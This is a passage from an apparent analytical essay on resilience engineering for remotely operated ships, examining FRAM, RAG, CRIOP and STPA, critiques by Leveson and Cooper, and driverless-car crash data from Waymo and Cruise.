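A model of a takeover on the fjord ship could have four functions. The table's entries are hypothetical, and a dash means the analyst found nothing important to record.

| Function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Time | Control | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software asks for help | No safe course found | Data link working | Sensor data | – | Limits set by designers | Alarm and response deadline |
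| Ship sends camera picture | Alarm | Cameras working | Bandwidth | – | – | Picture on the operator's screen |
| Operator assesses the situation | Alarm | Operator at the desk | Camera picture | Response deadline | Centre's procedure | Chosen manoeuvre |
| Operator takes the steering | Chosen manoeuvre | Operator logged in to this ship | Data link | Response deadline | Takeover procedure | Ship under the operator's control |

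The software's alarm starts both the camera picture and the operator's assessment, and its deadline limits both of the operator's functions. The camera picture is a resource for the assessment.

On an ordinary evening, the picture arrives 10 seconds after the alarm. The operator then needs 90 seconds to assess the situation and 20 to take over the steering. The total is 120 seconds, within the deadline of 200. A weak data link can delay the picture by a minute, and heavy traffic can shorten the deadline to 150 seconds.

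| Conditions | Picture arrives after | Operator has control after | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 10 seconds | 120 seconds | 200 seconds | 80 seconds to spare |
| Late picture | 70 seconds | 180 seconds | 200 seconds | 20 seconds to spare |
| Heavy traffic | 10 seconds | 120 seconds | 150 seconds | 30 seconds to spare |
| Late picture and heavy traffic | 70 seconds | 180 seconds | 150 seconds | 30 seconds too late |

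Neither the late picture nor the heavy traffic would cause trouble alone, so a company that tested them one at a time would approve the design. The two may also occur together more often than chance would suggest. If each affected one crossing in twenty, independently of the other, they would coincide on one crossing in 400. But on the evening of a harbour festival, the fairway is full of boats whose passengers crowd the mobile network that carries the picture. If both problems fall on the same evenings, they could coincide on as many as one crossing in twenty.

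A real operator would probably see the deadline approaching and hurry. The operator could cut the assessment to 50 seconds by checking only the forward camera, and would then have control after 140 seconds, ten seconds before the deadline. In FRAM terms, the chosen manoeuvre would be on time but imprecise. If nothing was coming up astern, the company would record a smooth takeover, even though the same shortcut would lead to a collision if another vessel was there.

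This example has only four functions, so an engineer could have found the missed deadline with a simple timeline. The times in seconds are an addition to the standard method. FRAM is more useful for larger systems, where its six aspects prompt an analyst to look for dependencies that a timeline leaves out. Here, the analyst might notice that the timing of the software's request for help does not depend on the quality of the link. If the software requested help a minute earlier whenever the link was slow, the operator would have 210 seconds and need 180.

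### Two vessel traffic centres

*Modelling Vessel Traffic Service to understand resilience in everyday operations* (Praetorius, Hollnagel and Dahlman, 2015) applies FRAM to two centres in northern Europe and complements the 2014 study of control modes. Praetorius's thesis, which summarises the article's manuscript, lists eight informants from four centres. The researchers interviewed three of them, observed a shift and held two group discussions. They wanted all eight to check the results in the second discussion, but only three could attend.

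One of the centres serves a large port and has a single operator on duty. The operator's main functions are to monitor traffic, give information, and grant or refuse ships permission to leave a berth or an anchorage. Other port services know hours ahead that a ship is coming, but the operator gets no notice until the ship enters the area. A ship can ignore a refusal, so the operator depends on the pilots or the harbour master to back up the decision. If another service passes on information late, the delay can affect several of the operator's functions at once.

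Staff from two countries jointly run the other centre, which monitors a tidal river leading to several ports with locks. Its model has 18 functions, including one for translating messages, because inland vessels often do not report in English. A traffic planner calculates when the tide will let the ships with the deepest draught through and where they can meet other traffic. In the model, the new way of taking on pilots adds at least three functions for the operators to supervise.

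The two models shared only two main functions, monitoring traffic and providing information. In nearly every function of both models, the operator was the control aspect. This makes the service flexible, but every new function adds to what the same person has to supervise. Praetorius concluded that planning helped the river centre anticipate more, but that its many couplings made it brittle. The port centre had less foresight and more freedom to adapt.

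That conclusion comes from the shape of the models. The researchers did not watch both centres go through a disruption, which would have tested whether the river centre is more brittle. Still, the models give a regulator good reason to doubt that a procedure written for one centre would suit the other. De Vries (2017) also used FRAM to study pilots and vessel traffic operators and found it valuable for describing their work, but added methods from ethnographic studies of work. Analysts can only include functions they have seen or been told about, and experienced people often don't mention what they do without thinking.

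### An uncrewed ship comes into port

Analysts can also model work that nobody does yet. In *Assessing the Impacts of Ship Automation Using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Ferreira and Praetorius (2022) model an uncrewed ship that approaches a major port under remote control until a crew and a pilot board and take manual control. A group of seven maritime experts helped develop the scenario, and two more groups discussed what the shore services would have to do.

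The function with the most couplings was the remote operation centre's communication of navigation updates. The centre would rely on the vessel traffic service for an overall picture of the traffic, and the traffic service would rely on the centre for updates on the uncrewed ship. But shipping companies would probably run these centres, and under rules like today's they might have no duty to keep the traffic service informed. An overloaded remote operator could stop sending updates just as the traffic became difficult.

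The handover to the boarding crew could go wrong in a similar way to the takeover on the fjord ship. If rough seas delay the crew, they may rush their checks of the ship's systems to keep to the arrival time. They would then take over assuming that everything they had not checked was in order. Until they formally take command, the officer in the remote centre remains responsible and has to relay their requests to the traffic service while the ship keeps moving towards the port.

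Ferreira deliberately modelled a bad case and estimated the variations, so the model does not show how often a handover would fail. It is more useful for identifying questions that a port could settle before the first ship arrives, such as what a remote centre must tell the traffic service and how long before arrival the crew must board.

### Would two analysts draw the same model?

Two analysts using FRAM to study the same work would probably reach different results, because FRAM has no standard for how finely to divide the work or where to stop. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, who have used FRAM extensively for automated driving, think that different users are unlikely to produce matching models of the same work. They also expect the same user to produce a different model on another occasion.

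The group therefore considers it unsuitable to test FRAM's reliability in the usual way, by having people repeat an analysis and comparing the results. It recommends combining documents, interviews, observation and simulation to make a model more trustworthy. Software can also check that a model's couplings are consistent, though a consistent model can still be wrong. These precautions are sensible, but if analysts are expected to disagree, that is a reason to run the test and measure how much they do. Two teams could model the same small takeover separately. If only one noticed that the operator needs the camera picture, the company should not rely on a single team.

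### Does a model match what drivers do?

The Munich researchers tested whether a FRAM model could predict behaviour. In *Interaction between drivers and automated vehicles*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues had modelled overtaking on a country road with 285 functions, such as judging the speed of an oncoming car. They used the model to recommend automation that adapts and works together with the driver, instead of full automation.

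For the test, 40 people in a driving simulator overtook a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. In some runs, the researchers made the car ahead brake, accelerate and weave. In others, they raised the speed of the oncoming cars from 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. They then identified which functions varied more and compared them with the model's predictions.

The table gives the results for the basic scenario and the 20 drivers who had no time limit. The last column shows how often predicting a change in every function would have been right.

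| Disturbance | Model predicted a change, and it occurred | Model predicted no change, and none occurred | Model correct overall | Correct if predicting a change every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic car ahead | 22 of 23 | 0 of 5 | 79% | 96% |
| Faster oncoming cars | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 53% | 60% |

The researchers had set 70 per cent as sufficient. By that standard, the model passed for the erratic car and failed for the faster oncoming cars. Even the pass is unconvincing, because the model did worse than a rule that needs no model (last column). Designers most want to know which parts of a task a disturbance won't affect, and the model was wrong about that in nine cases out of twelve.

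The FRAM model did not transfer well to other conditions either. When a lorry replaced the car ahead, the share of correct predictions for faster oncoming traffic fell to 27 per cent among the same drivers. The researchers concluded that analysts must adapt a FRAM model whenever conditions change, and that their procedure was better for calibrating a model than for validating it.

The experiment covered the effects of only two functions, and drivers rated some of their own performance. Its threshold for detecting a change may also have been too low. The researchers measured the difference between each driver's two runs, ignoring whether it was up or down, and compared the average difference with the margin of error for the group's mean. Two runs by the same person under identical conditions could differ by more than that margin, which would explain why almost everything appeared to change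 when the car ahead was erratic. A remote operation centre could run a better-controlled version by delaying the video in some simulated takeovers, repeating others unchanged, and checking whether the delay disturbed only the functions that the model had linked to it.

### Scoring the four abilities

FRAM analysts describe how work is done but do not score it. For organisations that want a score, Hollnagel developed the RAG, which has a set of questions for each of the four abilities. In the chapter *RAG* in *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel warns that each organisation has to reword the questions for its own work before using them.

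A general question about responding, for example, is how soon the organisation can respond at full capacity. The fjord company could turn this into a statement for staff to rate: "If two ships need help at three in the morning, a second operator is at a desk within ten minutes." For monitoring, staff could rate whether someone notices a weakening data link before it fails. A statement on anticipating might concern next summer's sailing races, and one on learning might be that the company made a change because of last quarter's interventions and checked that it worked.

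Staff rate each statement on a scale, for example from 1 (missing) through deficient, acceptable and satisfactory to 5 (excellent). The company plots the results on a radar chart with one axis for each ability. The chart shows only one point in time, so the company has to repeat the exercise to see whether anything has improved. Hollnagel intended the scores to help an organisation manage its own abilities, not to rank it against others.

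### Two centres with the same average

People will be tempted to rank them anyway. Suppose two remote operation centres, North and South, report these scores:

| Ability | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 3 | 1 |
| Monitor | 3 | 4 |
| Anticipate | 3 | 3 |
| Learn | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

South has excellent screens and holds a good discussion after every shift, but at night it has one operator and nobody to call. If two ships get into trouble then, that operator will see both problems early but can deal with only one. North would cope tolerably. Hollnagel stated in 2010 that a system lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. On that view, South's good marks for monitoring and learning cannot make up for its score of 1, although they do in the average.

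Averaging the ratings is also mathematically questionable because they are ranks. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from missing to deficient may not be as large as the step from satisfactory to excellent. The company could just as well score the five answers 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, because having no ability at all seems especially bad. North's average would stay at 3 and South's would fall to 2.75. If it scored them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 to reward good work, South's average would rise to 3.5. The same staff answers can therefore put South level with North, below it or above it, depending on scores chosen for convenience.

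A radar chart shows South's weak point clearly, but the area of the shape is a poor measure because it depends on the order of the axes. South's shape covers 16 units if monitoring and learning are next to responding, but 17.5 if anticipating and learning are. An average can also hide a weakness within a single ability. A centre that rates its procedures, training and tug contract at 5 and its night staffing at 1 still averages 4 for responding.

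Scores also depend on who answers. If managers rate night cover at 4 and the night shift rates it at 1, the average of 2.5 matches neither group's opinion. The disagreement is more useful than either number because it reveals a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. A company should therefore keep each group's answers separate, look at the lowest ones first and ask the reasons for them.

### What users of the RAG have found

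Much of the experience with the RAG comes from hospitals. *The application of Resilience Assessment Grid in healthcare*, a review based on a literature search in May 2021, found the method's usefulness unclear despite its growing popularity. The reviewers called the method promising, but wanted people to stop developing new versions and start using it to guide improvements.

In a more recent pilot, researchers gave a tailored version to 404 staff at three public hospitals. Statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups, and the researchers judged the final set of 29 questions valid and reliable. Such data are useful because, as Herrera and colleagues point out, Hollnagel's four abilities rest on pragmatic reasoning rather than data. But the researchers had started from four sets of questions, so the four groups may partly reflect how they built the questionnaire, and the result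 does not show that these are the abilities that keep a hospital running in a crisis.

Sakuda and Kitamura (2019) tried a different approach at Japanese nuclear power plants, a "brittleness-oriented" RAG that directs attention to where a plant might still be weak after introducing many safety measures. Over several years, they found it useful for making staff aware of possible weak points and for introducing them to other RAG surveys. A remote operation centre could borrow the idea by asking its night shift what would stop them from helping a second ship. Staff may find that easier to answer honestly than a request to rate their own ability to respond.

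### CRIOP

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), unlike FRAM and the RAG, is a procedure for checking whether an operator can read the alarms on a particular screen. Norwegian researchers and oil companies developed it around 1990 for offshore control rooms. It combines a checklist with an analysis of scenarios.

The checklist covers topics such as room layout, alarms, division of work, procedures and training. A review team answers each question and notes its evidence. If the answer is no, the team recommends a change and names someone to follow it up.

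In the scenario analysis, operators and designers choose a demanding event and draw it as a timeline, with a row for each person or system involved. At each point where an operator has to act, they ask whether the operator could notice what was happening, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision with the equipment in the room.

A design that passes the checklist can still fail in a scenario. The fjord company's team might agree that the alarms are in order of priority, then work through an evening when two ships ask for help within a minute of each other. Both alarms have top priority, and the screen switches to a full view of the second ship while the operator is still turning the first. Each ship's display meets its requirements, but nobody had considered how the displays would behave together.

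SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute, has revised the method for remote operation, automation and AI. Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues (2025), in *Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet* (Background and Results of the MAS Project), describe the changes as minor, with about 20 questions added and 10 removed. They want companies to use the whole method from the start of a project, with human factors specialists taking part. They also want companies to compare how ready the technology and the people are, since software may be fit for service before anyone has trained the operators or settled who is responsible for what.

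One of their recommendations connects CRIOP to resilience engineering. Companies should periodically compare work-as-done with work-as-imagined in critical areas, including contractors' work. A design-stage check can only cover work-as-imagined. Suppose the approved plan gives each of two night operators three ships. A year later, one of them routinely watches all six while the other eats or catches up on reports. The room still satisfies the checklist, but the response times its designers assumed may no longer hold. Reviewers who came back to watch a few night shifts would have a good chance of discovering the change.

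Johnsen and colleagues drew on accident investigations, published research, expert interviews and industry workshops. They report that the energy company Equinor regards CRIOP as an important result of the project. This is good support for the choice of questions, but it does not show how many accidents are prevented by answering them. The people who choose the scenarios also decide how demanding they are, and a company in a hurry to open its centre has some reason to choose easy ones.

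### Can any score predict performance?

A company planning a remote operation centre could reasonably use all three methods. A FRAM model describes the work and suggests which variations might combine, which the company can then test in a simulator. A CRIOP review can establish that a room meets stated requirements and that a group of operators managed to handle certain scenarios. RAG scores record what staff think of their organisation on the day they answer.

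None of these results is a forecast, and nobody appears to have shown that a high score on any of them leads to better performance later. The closest attempt is the Munich driving experiment, in which the model did worse than a simple guess. Herrera and colleagues observe that most findings in resilience engineering come from studying past events, although its supporters call for a proactive approach.

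In *RAG*, the epilogue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, Hollnagel argues that counting accidents or incidents cannot measure resilience. That is reasonable, since a poorly run centre can have a lucky year. But in *Introduction to the RAG*, Hollnagel (2010) also wrote, "If an organisation is resilient, then it is also safe," reasoning that when more things go right, fewer go wrong. This holds only if the amount of work stays the same. If a centre goes from 1,000 crossings with 20 failures to 2,000 crossings with 40, both its successes and its failures increase.

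If resilient organisations are safer, though, their scores should help predict how they later perform, and researchers could test this. Twenty remote operation centres could complete the RAG in January. Over the following year, a team that had not seen the scores would run one unannounced drill a month at each centre, in which two simulated ships needed help at once. In each of the 240 drills, the team would measure how long each ship waited and how early the operator called a colleague. If the centres with low scores for responding did no worse than the others, the questions would need rewriting. Until someone has done this, a regulator would be unwise to set a pass mark, but could still ask a centre like South how it plans to address its score of 1.

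## The argument for resilience engineering and its critics

Nobody has run such a test yet, so a company that adopts resilience engineering does so mainly on the strength of an argument. The argument has five premises:

1. No designer foresees every situation a vehicle will meet.
2. Automation cannot stretch its performance far beyond what its designers provided for.
3. People can.
4. They still can when they supervise from a distance and rarely act.
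5. Resilience engineering tells designers how to preserve that ability.

If all five premises are true, a company with automated ships has good reason to pay for its operators' capacity to adapt, and to use this framework to do so. Few people dispute the premise about foresight. Whether the premises about automation and people are true depends on how good the software is, which keeps changing. The last two premises have little evidence behind them.

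### Safety-I and Safety-II

In a 2014 book, Hollnagel set out his best-known distinction, between two views of safety he called Safety-I and Safety-II. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view respond to accidents, look for the failure behind each one and see people mainly as a hazard. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel argued that people constantly adjust their work to make it succeed, because no plan fits every situation, and that managers should study and support those adjustments.

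In the year the fjord ship bumped the quay twice, its operators also kept it safe in fog. A Safety-I manager would investigate the bumps, while a Safety-II manager would also ask what the operators did in the fog. Hollnagel wanted companies to combine the two approaches.

Safety-II is narrower than resilience engineering, although Herrera and colleagues observe that people increasingly confuse the two. Safety-II is mostly about ordinary work that goes well, while Woods's theory of graceful extensibility concerns events that push a system to its limits. An objection to learning from success therefore applies to Safety-II but may not apply to Woods's theory.

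### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-edited the founding volume of resilience engineering in 2006 and later became one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she had never met an engineer who thought it possible to foresee and prevent everything. Engineers call what they miss "unknown unknowns", and for at least 70 years they have worked proactively by looking for hazards before building anything. In her view, then, it is true that engineers cannot foresee everything, but this is no reason to prefer Hollnagel's approach to what they already do. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes money and attention from methods that work better.

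A later paper, Leveson's *Safety-III*, extends the argument to healthcare and other complex systems. One complaint is that nobody can design for "things going right", because the phrase is too broad. A chemical plant that is "going right" by meeting its daily quota may also release more toxic waste that day. Leveson prefers to start from hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. If the hazard is that a ship is too close to a ferry to stop in time, a designer can list the ways the ship could get into that state and block them.

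Leveson also argues that success leads to overconfidence. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a change in how operators worked, caused a massive overdose in a patient. People who skip a step without consequences conclude that the step was unnecessary. A remote operator who has shortened the camera check on 300 crossings without trouble will probably shorten it again, and a manager who studies only how those crossings succeeded may recommend the shortcut to others.

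The historical part of this critique is convincing for aircraft and weapons, where Leveson has done much of her work, but it fits shipping less well. The Swedish companies that Olsson and Praetorius studied learned mainly from failures, so Safety-I seems to describe some managers who run ships fairly well, though not the engineers who design aircraft.

The warning about overconfidence is harder to answer. A defender of Safety-II can reply that if a company records how many seconds were left at each takeover, as well as the outcome, it can see when a crossing ended well with almost no margin. This makes learning from ordinary work safer, but someone first has to decide which margins matter, and that takes the kind of hazard analysis Leveson recommends.

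### One unsafe control action

Leveson's own method, STPA, looks for accidents that result from inadequate control, including those in which every part works as specified. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, applied it to a ship supervised by a remote operator.

They first listed the losses to avoid: life, property, the mission and the operator's reputation. They then listed twelve hazards, such as delayed data, and drew the control structure, in which the operator sends commands through an interface to the ship's autonomous control system. That system sets speed and course, and information about the ship returns to the operator by the same route.

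For each command, an analyst asks how it could be unsafe. The operator might fail to give it when the ship needs it, or give it when it would cause harm. The operator might also give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long.

The first unsafe control action that Hasbullah and Theotokatos list is an operator not sending a necessary command because the interface has not provided information in time. They say this could lead to a collision after a missing navigational update, structural damage in severe weather, or an engine failure after nobody notices a critical reading. Because the problem is the timing of the information, it can occur even when the operator is alert and every device is working, and an engineer who checked the devices one by one could easily miss it.

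The last step is to turn the unsafe action into a requirement. Hasbullah and Theotokatos ask for adequate and timely feedback, which is too general to build from. The fjord ship needs 150 seconds to stop and its operator has 120 seconds to respond, so the interface must show a crossing ferry at least 270 seconds before the two would meet. It should also warn the operator when the picture is out of date, because a frozen image of an empty fairway can make the route look clear when it isn't.

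Hasbullah and Theotokatos used secondary data and acknowledge that this may limit the accuracy and practical relevance of their results. Their analysis illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show how often operators would get late information or whether the countermeasures would help. STPA also depends on what analysts know about the work, and an operator who has worked a few winter nights may know about delays that the diagrams leave out.

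### What both sides say about people

Leveson and the resilience engineers largely agree about why people belong in automated systems. Leveson writes that safety engineers keep people in these systems because people provide flexibility and can deal with unexpected events. But people can do so only if the design lets them, and Leveson draws three conditions from the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. People must be able to find out that something is wrong, have accurate information about the system's state while there is still time to prevent a loss, and have some way to intervene.

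At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and skilled operators lost both information and controls, which no amount of adaptability could make up for. Sætren's list for meaningful human control is close to Leveson's, and Praetorius's recommendations for vessel traffic services follow the same reasoning.

Leveson also accepts that operators' resilience will always have limits, because nobody can give them unlimited information or control over everything, though better design can "stretch those limits". This is consistent with Woods's views. The practical disagreement is about where to start. Leveson starts from hazards and works out what people need, while resilience engineers start by watching what people do. Hasbullah and Theotokatos suggest combining the two approaches, and a company designing a remote operation centre has no obvious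 reason not to.

### Three silent airliners

Surprises still occur in aviation, Leveson's main example of successful safety engineering. "The limits of Safety circa 2025", by Bram Couteaux, David Woods and colleagues, examines three incidents with Airbus A320neo and A321neo aircraft. The paper appears in a Lund University collection, *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety* (Woltjer and Bergström, 2026).

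The failure was in the system that manages the aircraft's radio and audio. It could disrupt voice radio and the data link. It could also disable the transponder, which reports the aircraft's position, and the collision-avoidance system, which relies on the transponder. Two of the aircraft came too close to other traffic that the crews did not know was there. French investigators concluded that the failure could compromise every safety barrier against a mid-air collision.

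Controllers who could neither see nor contact an aircraft improvised by looking for its position through military controllers and air defence units, and in one case on the public website Flightradar24, which turned out to be inaccurate. The crews had trouble diagnosing the fault because the aircraft could seem stable and then change again.

These incidents support the premise about foresight, though less strongly than they first appear to. An analyst who had traced everything that depended on the radio system might have found the problem in advance, so it may have been foreseeable. The incidents also show the benefits and risks of improvisation, since controllers found substitutes that nobody had planned for, but one substitute misled them.

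The European regulator had certified a remedy in December 2024, but airlines were not due to finish installing it until the end of 2026. The aircraft kept flying, though the investigators thought another incident likely before then. In October 2025 the regulator advised air traffic organisations to prepare for further failures, but Couteaux and colleagues heard that in December some of those affected still didn't know about the advice. They ask whether the authorities were half-heartedly relying on people to adapt. If so, this fits the old objection that praising resilience leaves operators to carry the risk. The paper is a research plan, with interviews still to come, so it doesn't answer the question.

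### Driverless cars and human drivers

Cars offer the best data on whether automation or people do better, because driverless fleets now cover enough miles to compare. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an independent study of Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

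Those figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count that size is about 49 to 82, which puts the reduction between about 60 and 76 per cent if the human rate is exact. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences in driving conditions are harder to rule out. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. A Chinese account of the study, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), adds that the rate in Austin was slightly higher than for human drivers, though over few miles. It also lists several limits. The cars did not use motorways. Half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.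 Nearly half of the miles were without passengers, so there were fewer people on board to get hurt. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, although that could mean its cars do more of their driving at night.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent relative to drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, so better brakes and sensors on ordinary cars would close little of the gap.

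Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 220 million miles up to March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's comparison, which shows 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that by September the company put the difference at 841 injury crashes. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the independent study and the insurance claims make a large error in its favour unlikely.

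Waymo's system is much safer than the average human driver in ordinary city driving. This means there is a great deal of evidence against using the argument for resilience engineering to defend putting a person back at the wheel.

But the IIHS compared people driving alone with a joint cognitive system of software and people. Waymo's fleet includes remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance, workers who retrieve stuck vehicles and managers who stop the service before a flood. The crash rates can't show how the same software would perform without these staff.

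### What an average hides

A fleet that crashed at every surprise of a certain rare kind could have almost the same average crash rate as one that handled them all. Suppose the surprise occurs once in ten million miles, so that a fleet would meet it five times in 50 million miles. If the cars crashed every time, those crashes would be five of the 64 in the IIHS study, and without them the rate would be 1.18 per million miles instead of 1.28.

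The problem gets worse as events get rarer. If a fleet drives 271 million miles without a particular kind of accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about one in 90 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars did all of it, that kind of accident could still happen over 30,000 times a year.

Rates per mile also treat each car's problems as separate. In the San Francisco power cut, a car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything did not raise the crash rate, so the fleet's average could improve even on its worst day of the year.

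*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) usefully goes beyond averages by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Because the method needs no mileage data, it can include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show which cars crash more often. An earlier study that the paper summarises found that, over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. A breakdown like this can reveal weaknesses only in familiar types of crash, because it can't include a type that nobody has seen.

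If software prevents thousands of ordinary collisions and causes a few strange ones, fewer people are hurt overall, so a rare surprise is not necessarily more important than a common danger. The strange collisions still matter because they show where a person could help the software.

### Can automation extend itself?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her as well. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and responded as programmed by pulling over, which dragged her about six metres. An attentive human driver would probably have realised that someone might be under the car, although the driver who hit her first drove away.

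The Cruise car and the stalled Waymo cars did what their designers had provided for, in situations the designers had not imagined. Both cases support the premise that automation can adapt only a little beyond what it was designed for. But three facts make that premise less secure than it was when Woods formed the theory. Modern driving software learns from data, so it responds to many scenes that no engineer described. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which shows that a fleet can get through much of an unusual event unaided. And a company can update every car after one failure, while each human driver has to learn separately.

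The premise is therefore best read as a claim about particular systems at a particular time. It fits the fleets of 2023 to 2026 in the worst unexpected situations they encountered. A shipping company planning a control room for the next 20 years can't assume the premise will stay true, and should check it again whenever the software changes.

### Are people any better?

People also perform worse when events surprise them, as the crew of Air France Flight 447 and the pilots in Casner's study did. Rescues such as the landing on the Hudson are famous partly because they were exceptional. Judging human adaptability by them is the kind of learning from success that Leveson warns against.

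A defender can reply that people make the system safer if they rescue more situations than they spoil, even if the software outperforms them overall. Suppose the fjord ship's software, left alone, would get into serious trouble on 50 of 10,000 crossings. An operator rescues 30 of those but causes serious trouble on five others by stepping in unnecessarily. That leaves 25 crossings with serious trouble, half as many as without the operator.

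Now suppose better software gets into trouble on only five crossings. An equally skilled operator still rescues 60 per cent of them, which is three, and still spoils five good ones. Seven crossings then go wrong, compared with five if nobody intervened. The ship would be safer without intervention because the operator has fewer crossings to rescue but spoils as many as before.

This is probably the most serious long-term difficulty for the argument, because it would arise even if people didn't get worse at the job. The company could reduce harmful interventions by having operators act mainly when the software requests help, or by letting the software reject bad advice, as Waymo does. But both remedies remove the operator's chance to correct software that hasn't detected a problem, as on the spoofed ship near the shoal.

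### Far away and rarely needed

There is even less evidence about people who supervise ships from land and seldom act. Bainbridge's irony applies fully to them, and the simulator studies of ship takeovers covered only a few ships for a short time. Saghafian and colleagues' *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction* concludes that human factors research and practice for such ships remain limited and lag behind the technology.

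The air traffic controllers in the Airbus incidents were also far from the vehicles they were trying to protect, and they adapted. This is good evidence that distance alone does not stop people from improvising. But controllers handle aircraft all day, so their example is no evidence about whether an operator who has not taken over a ship for months could do the same.

Resilience engineers can answer that adaptability is a goal, which a company can achieve by giving its operators practice, early information and fewer ships to supervise. That is reasonable, but it means adaptability can't be assumed, because it depends on what the company spends. A company unwilling to pay for these measures can't cite its operators' adaptability when it applies for approval. It would do better to invest in safer ways of stopping its ships, or keep a crew on board where stopping is dangerous.

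### Cooper's charge

Even if operators can adapt, resilience engineering may not help them do it. Dominic Cooper, of the safety firm BSMS, argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020) that nobody knows whether it improves safety. He groups Safety-II with related movements as the "New View" and describes their main ideas as untested propositions, with no peer-reviewed empirical evidence to show whether any of them are valid. He says their supporters fall back on traditional methods when they have a safety problem to solve. He also objects that Hollnagel keeps changing the definition of Safety-II, which makes it harder to test.

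Cooper calls the article a position paper and wrote it to start a debate. It is about occupational safety, the prevention of injuries at work, where companies can count falls and cuts every month. A remote operation centre mostly needs to prevent rare ship accidents. Leveson considers these almost entirely different fields and criticises Hollnagel for mixing them up. It would therefore be inconsistent to apply Cooper's verdict to shipping without further argument, although the demand for evidence applies to both fields.

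Couteaux and Anthony Smoker published a reply in 2026, also in the collection edited by Woltjer and Bergström. They searched for studies that had used Safety-II and reported empirical findings, and found five conference papers and two articles in peer-reviewed journals. The journal articles, on taxis in Beijing and on merchant shipping, compared the two approaches and found that individual behaviour was prominent under Safety-I and the organisation under Safety-II. This suggests that managers who adopt Safety-II will examine different factors, but neither article, as Couteaux and Smoker describe them, measured whether anyone became safer.

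The most relevant result comes from one of the conference papers, in which Couteaux studied how airline crews achieve a stabilised approach, where the aircraft nears the runway at the right speed and height and on the right path. Airlines usually investigate the minority of approaches that are not stabilised. Couteaux instead used 5,000 flights to work out how crews stabilised the others, then tried the lessons in a simulator. The airline then changed its procedures and training, and after a year unstabilised approaches had fallen by 37 per cent.

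That is a large improvement in something airlines care about. But the reply mentions no comparison group, so other changes during the year may have contributed. Couteaux also works for an airline and was assessing his own project. He measured success by counting approaches that went wrong, which is a Safety-I measure. This supports Hollnagel's view that Safety-I and Safety-II belong together, and it weakens any suggestion that Safety-II can do without counting failures.

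Couteaux and Smoker argue that Safety-II helps companies turn what experienced staff know into something the whole organisation can use, and that critics should judge it partly by that. They don't claim to have validated it. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that Safety-II has no practical value, but it doesn't refute Cooper's narrower point that peer-reviewed studies have not shown an improvement in safety. Landman's peer-reviewed experiment with airline pilots supports unpredictable training, which resilience engineers would welcome, but it tested one kind of exercise, not the Safety-II framework.

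### The field's view of itself

Some of the most useful criticism comes from Ivonne Herrera, Gesa Praetorius, Helene Degerman and Siri Wiig, who all work in the field. Praetorius carried out much of its research on shipping. Herrera and colleagues describe most maritime work as conceptual, and conclude that resilience engineering in shipping is still more an exercise for a small group of researchers than a practical way to improve safety. People rarely exaggerate the weaknesses of their own work, so this judgement deserves more weight than a rival's.

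Critics find it unclear how front-line operators benefit, and want firmer evidence that the measures researchers recommend to managers improve work as people actually do it. They also think the field depends too much on a few prominent figures and has little self-criticism, although it began as a critique of others. Work based on Woods's theory has begun to show encouraging results in software engineering and on railways, but these settings are very different from a ship's bridge.

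Herrera and colleagues state that their review is not systematic. They drew on selected books and papers and their own experience, so they could have missed a good maritime trial. The methods for modelling and scoring resilience also lack evidence that they predict performance, so the premise about the framework is the least secure of the five for shipping. The framework gives designers sensible questions to ask, but nobody has shown that designers who ask them build safer control rooms than those who use STPA and ordinary human factors engineering.

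### A fair trial

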